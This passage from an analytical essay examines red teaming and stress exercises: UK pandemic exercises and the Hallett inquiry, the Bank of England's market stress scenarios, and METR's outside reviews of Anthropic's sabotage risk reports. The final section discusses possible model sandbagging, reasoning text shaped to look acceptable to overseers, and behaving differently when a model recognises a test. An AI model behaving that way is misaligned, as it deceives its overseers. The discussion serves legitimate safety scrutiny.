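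By June 2020 the UK government had not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Scotland had fewer incomplete recommendations when the pandemic struck, eight of 22, but the two totals come from different dates and officials may not have judged completion in the same way. Scotland's unfinished work also included some of the most important items, such as expanding social care and checking that protective masks fitted their wearers. Its preparedness board met every two months from 2017 until November 2018, then did not meet for about seven months. In Wales, officials seem to have waited for the stalled UK board to update the 2011 national influenza strategy before finishing their own work.

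### Known weaknesses and untested assumptions

The table shows what had happened by early 2020 to some of the weaknesses that the two exercises exposed, according to Hallett.

| Weakness | Exercise | Position in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison of quarantine with self-isolation | Alice | Not completed |
| No briefing on South Korea's response to MERS | Alice | Not completed |
| Too little spare capacity in health and social care | Cygnus | Plans incomplete |
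| Too little capacity to manage excess deaths | Cygnus | Some work completed |

Giving each of these weaknesses an owner, a budget and an enforced deadline could have dealt with most of them. Other weaknesses were never listed. No exercise in any of the four nations tested an epidemic or pandemic of a new disease, so nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdown. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, so participants could not try to stop the virus early. Alice dealt with a new kind of disease and Cygnus, only eight months later, dealt with a very large outbreak, but neither the department nor Public Health England asked what would happen if a new disease caused an outbreak that large.

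Hallett concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had held better exercises and acted on the lessons of earlier ones. Acting on the lessons alone would probably have helped social care most. It would have helped testing much less, because even implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have produced a system that could trace hundreds of thousands of people.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry returned to this gap in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), published on 19 November. According to a summary in Vesti.bg's *Нов доклад разкрива провал в началото на COVID-19 пандемията* (2026), a Bulgarian news article that draws on the *Independent*, scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but for several months the UK had no system for mass testing, tracing or isolation. Existing arrangements could handle only a limited number of cases. In March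 2020 the authorities stopped testing and tracing in the community because they lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. Exercise Alice had not tested the assumption that outbreaks would stay small, which proved wrong within weeks.

Hallett also criticises the exercises for leaving out local bodies, since only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. This probably made flaws in local plans less hard to detect than it seems. A random sample of eight forums has about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one with a flaw that affects ten of the 42, though the chance falls to about 35 per cent if the flaw affects only two. Eight forums could therefore have been enough to expose common flaws, provided they were not unusually well prepared and the exercise tested their plans properly.

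The greater problem was that the other 34 forums missed the chance to learn by taking part, and the government shared the results poorly. Every forum was on the distribution list for the Cygnus report, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained it only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The association learned of Alice only in autumn 2022. Mark Lloyd, its chief executive, told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". The Royal College of Nursing and private care homes also could not learn from Cygnus or suggest improvements.

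The exercises also overlooked the particular needs of vulnerable people, although earlier pandemics had made health inequalities worse. Two experts on health inequalities, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, read the documents from 12 exercises at the Inquiry's request and found no mention of these needs.

### Groupthink or narrow questions?

Many witnesses blamed groupthink for Britain's lack of preparation, including David Cameron, George Osborne and Hunt, who had been prime minister, chancellor and health secretary in the years before the pandemic. This explanation is convenient for people who were in charge because it spreads responsibility across everyone. Hallett accepts it in part, but notes that the word by itself only describes an outcome. She places most of the blame on the leaders of the responsible organisations.

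She identifies three mistaken beliefs that the UK government and the devolved administrations shared: that the country was well prepared, that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic, and that they did not need to study measures such as social distancing in advance. Outside praise strengthened the first belief. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the UK second overall and first for its ability to respond rapidly to an epidemic. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that the index "proved a very poor indicator" of how countries fared in a real pandemic.

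Two witnesses rejected the diagnosis of groupthink: Jenny Harries, chief executive of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, a historian of public health who advised the Inquiry. Kirchhelle pointed out that the weaknesses were well known before Covid-19 and that officials had not acted on the warnings. This fits the 14 unfinished lessons but not the failure to think about lockdown, which was not a well-known weakness.

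The way the government used its experts explains that failure better than groupthink does. Even independent-minded people can all miss the same problem if each answers a narrow question and assumes someone else is handling the broader one. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he would have been very surprised if a scientific committee had raised such a drastic social intervention between emergencies without a request from a senior politician. The government's advisory group on new respiratory viruses answered the questions the health department sent it and did not advise on hypothetical future viruses. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the group, admitted she had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing the wider issues.

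Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, thought it would have been absurd for him to overrule scientists, but he regretted not wondering, "Have they asked the right questions?" He thought that perhaps only an amateur could ask that.

### The argument for outside red teams

Hallett calls external scrutiny "the essential antidote" to groupthink and recommends red teams as one way to provide it. Their members would be less likely to share an institution's accepted ideas and would have less to fear from questioning them. They could assess evidence, challenge assumptions, look for flaws in logic, consider the people a plan would affect, test how it might fail and suggest alternatives. Hallett wants the teams to include both experts and non-experts, as the Ministry of Defence's handbook also recommends.

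Similar groups of outside experts had already helped with the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, and some documents called them "challenge groups". However, at least one of them, the Behavioural Science Expert Group, had a narrow remit. Its members could dispute the answers to the government's questions but could not easily add questions of their own. Outside risk assessment, Hallett found little evidence that the UK government regularly used red teams in its emergency planning, or that the devolved administrations used them at all.

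Her Recommendation 9 asks each of the four governments to bring in red teams from outside government and the Civil Service to challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind preparations for emergencies that affect the whole of society. She also wants ministers to hear the teams' views directly, so that officials can't settle a disagreement before ministers know about it.

A red team would have done little about the lack of capacity in social care, because officials already knew of it and a critic would only have repeated what was on their list of 22 lessons. But a red team might well have caught the reliance on influenza. In 2017 the World Health Organization listed MERS and SARS among the diseases that most urgently needed research, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection. Even without foreseeing Covid-19, outsiders who compared this list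 with Britain's plans could have asked why the large exercises were all about influenza.

For this reason, a less prominent proposal in Hallett's report may be more valuable. Outside experts in science, economics and the social sciences would challenge the planning of each exercise, to encourage people to ask "what if" questions. Such a group could have asked what would happen after the 50th case in Alice, and could have requested a scenario for Cygnus that began in the first week. The proposal appears in the text of the report but not in its recommendation on exercises, which makes it easier for a government to overlook.

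### The government's reply

In January 2025 the UK government (2025) broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations. It was already opening the National Security Risk Assessment, its classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, to more outside challenge. But it kept the "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of each risk, as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. The Inquiry had wanted governments to rely less on such single scenarios.

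The government has a good practical argument, since a capability that can handle a severe case can often handle milder ones. But preparing for the worst case of one disease can leave a country without the tools it needs for a less deadly one. Cygnus, for example, simulated a pandemic with up to 400,000 excess deaths, and participants who joined in its seventh week had little use for contact tracers. The government also said that departments must consider several scenarios and that it would make the variations more prominent, which should help if officials use them in exercises.

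In July 2025, the UK government (2025) reported that it had set up five groups of outside experts to review the risk assessment and expected to have three more ready by early 2026. The groups had already commented on subjects such as human welfare, behavioural science, security and essential services. Specialists in economics and in the needs of vulnerable people were due to join the next round, which began in June 2025. The groups fill some of the gaps in the old exercises, but they will repeat the weakness of the earlier challenge groups if members may comment only on the risks and scenarios that officials give them.

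The government was also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering to pilot a different kind of risk assessment, which focuses on how well the country could respond to a broad range of scenarios rather than how likely each one is. This suits frontier risks because a health agency can find out how many tests its laboratories could process a day without knowing how likely a pandemic is.

Under the update's timetable for red teams, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science would run a pilot in autumn 2025 as part of a review of the country's emergency capabilities. The full assessment would follow in January and February 2026. By autumn 2026, the Government Office for Science would lead a broader red-team service that departments and the Cabinet Office could use to test their planning. It is unclear whether the government kept to these dates. A published list of the assumptions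 that the pilot challenged, with each department's answers, would show that the red team had met and whether it had made any difference.

The design differs from what the Inquiry recommended. Hallett wanted red teams to be used regularly and systematically, but departments would call on the service case by case, and those with the weakest plans may be the least willing to ask. The Cabinet Office could request a red team on a department's plans, which would help if it were willing to insist. The Government Office for Science is also part of the government. It can recruit outsiders, as it does for the scientific group that advises ministers in emergencies, but the update does not guarantee that every member of a red team will come from outside government.

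Scotland would probably need its own arrangement for red teaming, because Recommendation 9 applies to the Scottish government separately and the new service is for the Cabinet Office and the departments that lead on particular risks. Scotland is also further behind on outside challenge, though it implemented more of the lessons from Cygnus. A red team in London could still help Scotland indirectly, because the devolved administrations relied on the same scientific advice as the UK government between emergencies and so inherited some of the same mistakes.

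### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, which the government calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history, took place mainly on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. The three days covered the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and measures to limit the harm once it had spread. The imaginary virus was a new enterovirus, from the group that includes polio. According to the *Telegraph*, it was most lethal to children and could cause respiratory failure, swelling of the brain and, rarely, paralysis. Participants closed schools, and in the third phase the simulated government declared a national lockdown.

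This was a better test than Cygnus in several ways. It began when the disease emerged, which gave participants a chance to contain it. It used a disease other than influenza and included a lockdown, which no British exercise before Covid-19 had done. Because the disease mainly harmed children, participants had to weigh school closures differently and could not simply repeat what they had done in 2020. However, the July update, written two months before the exercise, mentions no red team to challenge the scenario.

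Participation was also much wider. Every government department took part, as did the devolved governments, local resilience forums and organisations outside government, according to the UK government's March 2026 press release *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. There were thousands of participants. The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026. Recovery deserves its own test because decisions that save lives in the first month can cause harm that lasts for years, such as lost schooling.

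The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) came out on 25 March, less than five months after the last main day of Pegasus. It replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which the readiness board had never finished updating. The new strategy draws on early findings from the exercise, and its actions for England run to 2030. The UK Health Security Agency is to build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing and to stockpile the chemicals and equipment needed for testing. The government will draft a bill covering a range of pathogens, prepare options for protecting communities, and review every department's pandemic plans. The government says that about £1 billion of investment in health protection supports this work.

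These plans address many of the weaknesses that the earlier exercises had exposed or left untested. It is harder to judge how much Pegasus influenced them. The government had committed itself to a new strategy before the exercise, and had originally hoped to publish it in autumn 2025. It had also announced £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection in its 2024 budget. The Inquiry had called for large-scale testing and tracing in July 2024, after Covid-19 had shown the need for both. The broad direction was therefore set before Pegasus, though the exercise may have changed the details or persuaded ministers to act sooner.

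Other critics think the government is still preparing too narrowly. In *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared. Its complaint is about resilience in general more than pandemics. The committee considers most current plans out of date because they deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyber-attack, rather than several at once.

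The history of the readiness board supports this criticism. Its plans depended on having enough staff to carry them out, but Brexit preparations took the staff away. Future exercises could test this assumption cheaply by removing a third of the participants halfway through, to simulate another emergency, and seeing which tasks stop.

### When to publish the results

Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan naming who will do what. Both would go into a UK-wide online archive. Governments could withhold material on national security grounds. The UK government agreed to publish the results of its largest exercises but said this might take "up to 12 months", because it needs time to debrief participants, evaluate the evidence and have the findings reviewed.

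For Pegasus, three months from the last main day would have ended on 30 January 2026, and 12 months on 30 October. The UK government promised the full report for winter 2026, at least 13 months after that day, and it did not appear to be out in early December. The government could argue that the exercise would not be over until after the recovery phase, so the months should be counted from then. If so, a government could easily delay publishing everything from the earlier phases of an exercise by adding a late one.

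The government was confident enough in the early findings to use them in a national strategy in March, and it could have published them then, even though a careful report on an exercise with thousands of participants may well take more than three months. A short list of what went wrong, with an official responsible for each item, would have been enough to begin with. Publication is only part of the problem, since ministers discussed Cygnus within four months and the work still stalled. Publishing the Cygnus report promptly might have led nurses, councils and care homes to ask why.

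One lesson of Cygnus in 2016 was that the country needed a central store of plans and guidance, but in July 2025 officials were still testing ways to create an online repository for exercise reports. Until the Pegasus report is published, outsiders can read what the government decided to do after the exercise but cannot check whether it chose to fix the worst problems or the easiest ones.

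## A market stress exercise for banks and funds, 2023–2026

In June 2023 the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, launched what it called a system-wide exploratory scenario to find out whether the plans of banks and investment funds were compatible. Banks and funds rely on each other, much as the NHS's plans in Exercise Cygnus relied on spare capacity that social care did not have.

Two recent crises had prompted the exercise. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors around the world rushed to turn assets into cash. In autumn 2022, the price of gilts (British government bonds) fell so fast that pension funds investing with borrowed money had to sell gilts, which pushed the price down further.

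Both crises involved repo and margin calls. In a repo, a firm borrows cash for a short time by selling a security, usually a bond, and agreeing to buy it back. A margin call is a demand for more cash or securities to cover a position that has lost value or become riskier.

### Two rounds of answers

About 50 firms took part, according to the final report by the Bank of England (2024). They included large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect margin from both, also took part. Together the participants accounted for more than 60 per cent of trading in gilts in 2023.

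The imaginary crisis began with a sudden rise in geopolitical tension and lasted ten working days. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in 2022. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund collapsed, and rating agencies downgraded several governments, including Britain's. Each of the two main price movements had happened before, but the combination was unfamiliar, and nobody knew how the firms would react to each other.

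The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* dates the first round to November 2023. In that round, funds and insurers worked out their losses day by day and explained what they would sell or borrow. Banks stated which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy. All the firms estimated the margin they would pay or receive. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market, and compared what each firm expected the others to do with what the others intended.

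For the second round, the Bank and two other regulators met the firms and told them where their expectations did not match. The Bank also made the scenario more severe, to reflect what the firms' combined actions would have done to the market. Corporate bonds lost more value and repo became harder to get. The firms then reconsidered their answers.

In effect, the firms served as a red team for each other. A fund could learn from a bank's answer that its plan would fail, which even careful staff at the fund could not have discovered on their own. Green's role-plays had a similar advantage over solitary judgement, but his participants negotiated face to face. Here the firms exchanged only two sets of answers, and the Bank passed on what it had learned from them.

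### Loans that banks did not intend to make

The clearest mismatch was over repo. More than half of the participating fund managers considered extra repo an option for meeting at least some urgent needs. The Bank of England found that over a third of these managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have granted extra repo. That is more than a sixth of all the fund managers in the exercise, and these were mostly large and sophisticated firms.

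The banks had enough cash and were willing to renew existing loans to almost all the participating clients, but they would have lent more to fewer than a fifth of them, mainly because they feared defaults. Each bank's caution was reasonable. A fund testing its own plan could easily have missed this reluctance, since it would have had to guess what its banks would do.

The refusals did little damage in this scenario because the funds wanted only a little extra repo and could usually draw on their cash instead. The exercise revealed a false assumption but did not show that it would have caused a crisis. With smaller cash buffers, more funds would have needed the loans.

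Firms also misjudged initial margin, the security that central counterparties collect in case a member defaults. The members' median estimate was nine times the central counterparty's own figure. Many members assumed margin would jump as it had in recent crises, but the central counterparties' models already included those crises, so they needed to ask for less this time. The mistake made firms too cautious, but expecting margin to behave as it did recently could make them complacent after several calm years.

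### Everyone selling the same bonds

Insurers, funds and other non-banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls. Pension schemes, insurers and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which help pension schemes match their future payments, owed £92 billion of this. They met most of the calls by pledging bonds they already held. The LDI funds then asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their reserves.

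Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell if this happened. Their lists were similar, and many included corporate bonds. Insurers and banks wanted to sell corporate bonds too, but banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion of them. Other buyers would need weeks or months to arrange finance, study the companies that had issued the bonds, and convince themselves that prices had stopped falling. About £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled. When the Bank lowered the price in the second round, insurers and pension schemes bought a little more, but £2 billion remained unsold.

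A pension scheme testing itself would check whether it owned enough bonds to sell, but might never check how many other schemes planned to sell the same bonds that week. Foulger (2024), a Bank official, makes the general point in the speech *The SWES* that actions that are rational for each firm can together create a risk, and that studying one sector at a time may miss it. Adding more schemes to a test would not have revealed this risk if each had looked only at its own holdings.

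The gilt market held up better. Non-banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with the £38 billion that pension and LDI funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Banks and hedge funds bought roughly as much as the others sold. But these sales used up 70 per cent of what banks were willing to hold without charging more for the risk, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

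This result was also out of date by the time it appeared. The firms had based their answers on their positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market. A year later, the funds were net borrowers of about £50 billion. To its credit, the Bank of England also published a calculation based on these later positions. It found that if the same shock struck then, and banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10 per cent, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and exhaust the banks' willingness to buy.

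### Working backwards from failure

An ordinary stress test estimates the damage a given shock would do, while a reverse stress test starts with a failure, such as a fund being unable to pay a margin call, and works back to the conditions that would cause it. The firm then asks whether those conditions are plausible and what it could do about them. British regulators began requiring banks and insurers to do this after the 2008 financial crisis.

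Suppose a fund holds £200 million of gilts whose price falls by about 20 per cent for each percentage point that yields rise. (Investors say that such gilts have a duration of 20 years.) The fund has to cover any loss in cash. It has £30 million and expects to borrow another £30 million through repo. The rise in yields that would break it is roughly:

breaking point = available cash ÷ (value of gilts × duration)

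With the loan, the fund can withstand a rise in yields of 60 ÷ (200 × 20) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Without the loan, it can withstand 0.75 points. Yields rose by 1.15 points in the Bank's scenario, so the fund's survival depends on the assumption that its own bank would agree to lend. The fund should next ask its bank whether it would.

The Bank of England's figures imply that each 1 per cent cut in repo lending to hedge funds in late 2024 could have led to about £0.5 billion of gilt sales. If the funds had sold only long-dated gilts, a 1 per cent cut would have used up all that the banks were willing to buy in the exercise. This calculation is pessimistic, because some funds would have used cash instead, but it shows that the banks had little capacity to absorb sales.

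Like Dewar's scenarios, reverse stress testing suits frontier risks because it doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the failure is. Dewar's scenarios start with a failed assumption, but a reverse test starts with a failed plan and looks for the assumptions that could have caused the failure, so it can find some that nobody had listed.

Computer failures would be a good subject for a reverse test. The Bank's scenario did not include any, although the Bank asked firms about operational problems that might arise during the crisis. Firms generally did not quantify these problems, and many thought the financial effects would be minor. But several also observed that asset managers increasingly outsource parts of their operations, and that a provider serving many clients could become a bottleneck. In a reverse test, a fund would work out how long such a provider would have to be out of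 action before the fund missed a margin call. If the answer were four hours, the fund would have good reason to arrange a backup, even if nobody could estimate the chance of a cyber-attack.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that cyber and operational risks were becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because AI agents had become more sophisticated and hard to control.

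A group using this method will still miss some causes if its members share a blind spot. Managers can also choose a failure so extreme that only an absurd chain of events could lead to it, and then conclude that they are safe. An outsider should therefore choose the failure and ask for combinations of small problems as well as single large ones.

### What regulators and firms changed

Most of the improvements described in the final report came before the exercise. After 2022, regulators told LDI funds to hold larger reserves, and pension schemes found faster ways to send them money. The liabilities that schemes hedged through LDI fell from about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021 to £600 billion two years later. These changes, which the exercise did not cause, help explain why the gilt market coped in the scenario.

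The authorities concluded that the exercise showed the existing guidance on LDI was effective. They had an interest in this conclusion because the guidance was their own. But the fall in LDI funds' borrowing does not depend on anyone's opinion, and it makes the conclusion believable for a shock of this size.

The Bank was also developing a way to lend directly to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds when the gilt market is in severe trouble. The refusals of repo strengthen the case for this, but they don't fully explain it, because the Bank could already draw lessons from the 2022 crisis. When the report came out, the Pensions Regulator also planned to explore better data on what schemes would sell in a crisis, and the Bank planned to build its own model of the system so that it could repeat the analysis with fewer resources.

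The Financial Policy Committee judged in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024) that the exercise had improved its understanding of how firms might behave, which is a real but vague benefit. The most definite consequence is that the Bank decided to run a second exercise on a different market.

For firms, the report mostly lists things they "should consider", such as preparing to do without extra repo. A fund could follow this advice without changing its plan. The simplest way to check whether funds acted on it would be to ask the managers who had counted on extra repo whether they had since obtained a firm commitment from a bank, increased their cash or reduced their borrowing. The Bank could publish the totals without naming anyone.

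### Whether firms would do what they said

All the main results rest on what firms said they would do. The Bank checked their answers against its own model and asked why some differed from what the same firms had done in earlier crises. It also had answers from both sides of many transactions, which is better than surveying one side. But the firms knew that regulators would read their answers, so they had an incentive to appear prudent. They also had time to think, whereas in a real crisis a manager might have an hour and incomplete information. Like Jeremy Hunt during Cygnus, managers may also reject a planned action when they have to authorise it.

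The Bank of England warned that in a real crisis, bank executives might be less willing to buy and hold large amounts of bonds than they said in the exercise. If so, even fewer funds would get extra repo, so the warning about repo would still be right. But the finding that gilts held up is less secure, because it depended on banks being willing to buy them.

Five banks accounted for 85 per cent of the £4 billion of corporate bonds that banks were willing to hold. If one of the five withdrew, about 17 per cent of this capacity would be lost on average. Because the outcome could depend on decisions by a few executives, averages across 50 firms can give a false sense of precision.

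The choice of participants probably made access to repo look better than it was. The sample was weighted towards large firms, and most banks said they would protect their larger and preferred clients if they had to cut lending. Smaller funds would probably have been among the first to lose their loans.

### The second exercise: private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private equity and private credit. Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and private credit funds lend to companies directly. Together they have grown from $3 trillion to about $11 trillion worldwide in a decade. The Bank says that companies backed by private equity employ more than two million people in Britain, and that the ability of these markets in their current form to withstand a long recession is "largely untested".

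This topic is closer to a frontier risk than that of the first exercise, because there is no equivalent of the 2022 gilt crisis to compare the answers with. Valuing a private company or loan also takes considerable judgement, so two firms could report different losses on similar assets.

On 19 June 2026, the Bank of England sent the scenario to 46 participants, including Blackstone, KKR, large banks, insurers and pension funds. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes it as a severe but plausible global recession lasting five years. Supply chains break down, energy prices rise sharply, and a hardware shortage hurts technology companies. British inflation and interest rates both reach 7 per cent, and unemployment peaks at 7.5 per cent, according to LBC's *Private credit firms to begin stress-testing against deep global recession*.

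The exercise again has two rounds. If every lender expects someone else to refinance a struggling company, comparing their first answers should reveal it.

Participation is voluntary, and the Bank cannot compel private credit firms to join (City AM, *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*). The asset managers that agreed to take part account for about half of private lending to companies. A firm with something to hide could have stayed away, though many of the best-known firms are participating. The Bank also lets participants use outside advisers (Lyon, 2026, *Private credit firms draft in City advisers to help with 'meltdown' stress test*). Advisers may improve the modelling, but they make it harder to tell what a firm's own managers would do under pressure.

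In January 2026 a House of Lords committee called on the Bank to finish the work urgently. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, kept to the original timetable, citing the constraints on participating firms. Meanwhile, events had begun to test some of the same assumptions. City AM reported that several large American lenders had restricted withdrawals from private credit funds after a wave of requests. The committee had a good argument for faster updates, because a list of mismatches is useful even before anyone has finished estimating their size.

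The Bank planned to release initial information in July and more later in the year, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). On 18 November Nathanaël Benjamin, a senior Bank official, indicated that the interim results would be published soon, according to tradingcenter.it's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato*, an Italian article relaying a Bloomberg report. In the first exercise, the Bank published its early observations seven months after the first round began. At that pace, the interim results would be due in January 2027. The final report is due in early 2027.

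### Companies outside finance

Central banks can demand data from many firms and compare their answers, but ordinary companies usually run exercises alone and have little reason to publish the results. This makes it hard to find out whether the exercises help. Success stories published by consultancies deserve little weight because the consultancies sell the exercises and choose which clients to write about.

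The more independent accounts, from Contact Energy, the game development teams and Savannah River Site, are mixed. They show that exercises can expose problems in ordinary organisations. They do not establish that exercises improve decisions, because there are few cases and none includes a comparison with similar decisions made without an exercise.

A convincing trial would have to be large. Suppose that a fifth of a company's factories suffer a serious stoppage within two years, and that exercises would halve this rate. Researchers would need about 200 factories with exercises and 200 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many, so several would have to cooperate, perhaps through an insurer that already records their losses.

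A company can copy the most useful part of the Bank's method without waiting for such a trial. If its emergency plan relies on a supplier's spare stock, it can ask the supplier how much there is and how many other customers have been promised it. Suppose the supplier has 1,000 spare pumps and ten customers each expect to receive 300 in an emergency. Each customer's plan looks sound by itself, but together they need three times as many pumps as the supplier has.

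## Outside review of risk decisions at AI companies, 2025–2026

Few companies publish their risk exercises, but some AI companies have started to let outsiders examine their reasoning and publish criticism. In October 2025, Anthropic published an argument that its deployed Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Two critiques accompanied it, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR, a non-profit evaluator formerly called ARC Evals.

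*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the exercise as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. No decision depended on the result yet, and Anthropic (2025) stated that the pilot was "not currently load-bearing" because its Claude Opus 4 model had not crossed the relevant threshold. The model was already in use, so the reviewers could not have delayed its release. The low stakes probably made it easier for the company to be open.

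### What the reviewers saw

The internal reviewers came from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the pilot's lead author writes that the team had all the information the authors had, checked their facts and redid much of the analysis. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the outside review in unusual detail. METR began on 20 August with an unredacted draft of the risk report. Anthropic also gave it sample data from earlier tests, the evidence behind the threshold decision, and a draft of the internal team's critique. Because METR read the draft critique early, its agreement with the internal team is weaker evidence than agreement between two reviewers who had no contact.

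METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that it expected the conclusions to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one and briefly explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Another was that the company knew of no special reason to think its test results were misleading. The method resembles Dewar's, except that outsiders wrote the list. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

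Questions from METR led Anthropic to find a mistake in its argument. Claude writes out some of its reasoning as it works, and reviewers treat this text as evidence of what the model is doing. The text is less trustworthy if training has pressured the model to make it look acceptable. Anthropic first said that such pressure had been negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company investigated and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of its argument and later published information about the problem.

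This is a good example of detection and uptake, though on a narrow point. METR's question led the company to look for the evidence, which METR had not found itself.

METR had less success checking the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed private interviews. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that a particular answer was false and would say so, one interview would have a 20 per cent chance of revealing this, five a 67 per cent chance and ten an 89 per cent chance. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models, so parts of the review still relied on trust.

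### Which arguments were weak

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its text in response, so the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR did not think any of the remaining issues overturned the conclusion.

Two of the three significant issues concerned what Anthropic could infer from finding no bad signs. Anthropic argued that a model with dangerous motives would very probably have revealed them somewhere in its reasoning or behaviour. METR thought Anthropic was overconfident about this. It also thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

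The formula for Team B's undetected submarine system shows why the difference matters. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous motive, and testers would notice it 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1.1 per cent. If they would notice it only half the time, finding nothing reduces the chance only to about 5.3 per cent. If METR was right, Anthropic was too reassured by an unsuccessful search, whereas Team B treated one as a reason for alarm.

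The third issue was that Anthropic had rated some kinds of sabotage as too complex for the model without explaining how it judged their complexity. METR pointed out that the complexity could depend heavily on the company's own precautions.

METR accepted the conclusion despite these gaps partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so a flaw that was harmless in 2025 could matter a great deal later. METR therefore asked Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence, if wrong, would change its conclusion, and to make more predictions about models' performance. It also recommended more effort to collect and document incidents, since a report of no incidents is convincing only if the company has looked for them properly.

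Anthropic withheld short passages about how it trains models, filters data and conducts internal research. METR saw both the full and redacted versions, judged the redactions reasonable, and told readers which ones affected its assessment. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, but changed nothing. METR wrote that the process had not affected its conclusions or tone, though readers could not check this themselves.

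### Reviews of later risk reports

Outside review became more regular in 2026, when Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For a separate February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report on 3 March. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and described the differences between them, which is close to the dated record that a red team should leave.

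In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review of the February Risk Report's section on the danger that AI systems could automate AI research and so speed up their own development. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Anthropic then proposed changes to the text, which METR assessed in an updated review. Improving the reasoning in a document is useful, but it is a smaller result than changing how the company trains or releases a model.

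METR also piloted a review across several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that participants had no right to approve publication, unlike in some earlier arrangements, and warns that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

On 5 November METR published two further assessments of Anthropic. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is a signpost in Dewar's sense, so a dispute about whether the company has passed it matters more than one about wording.

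The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR judged that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, which makes it harder for readers to rely on METR's judgement alone.

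Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

This is a serious argument, but it also suits the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which reason justified each redaction. METR saw far more of the company's data in 2026 than in the pilot, but the public could check less of the reasoning. A second evaluator with the same access, or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could read the full version and report whether the conclusions follow from it.

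### The tests that were not sealed

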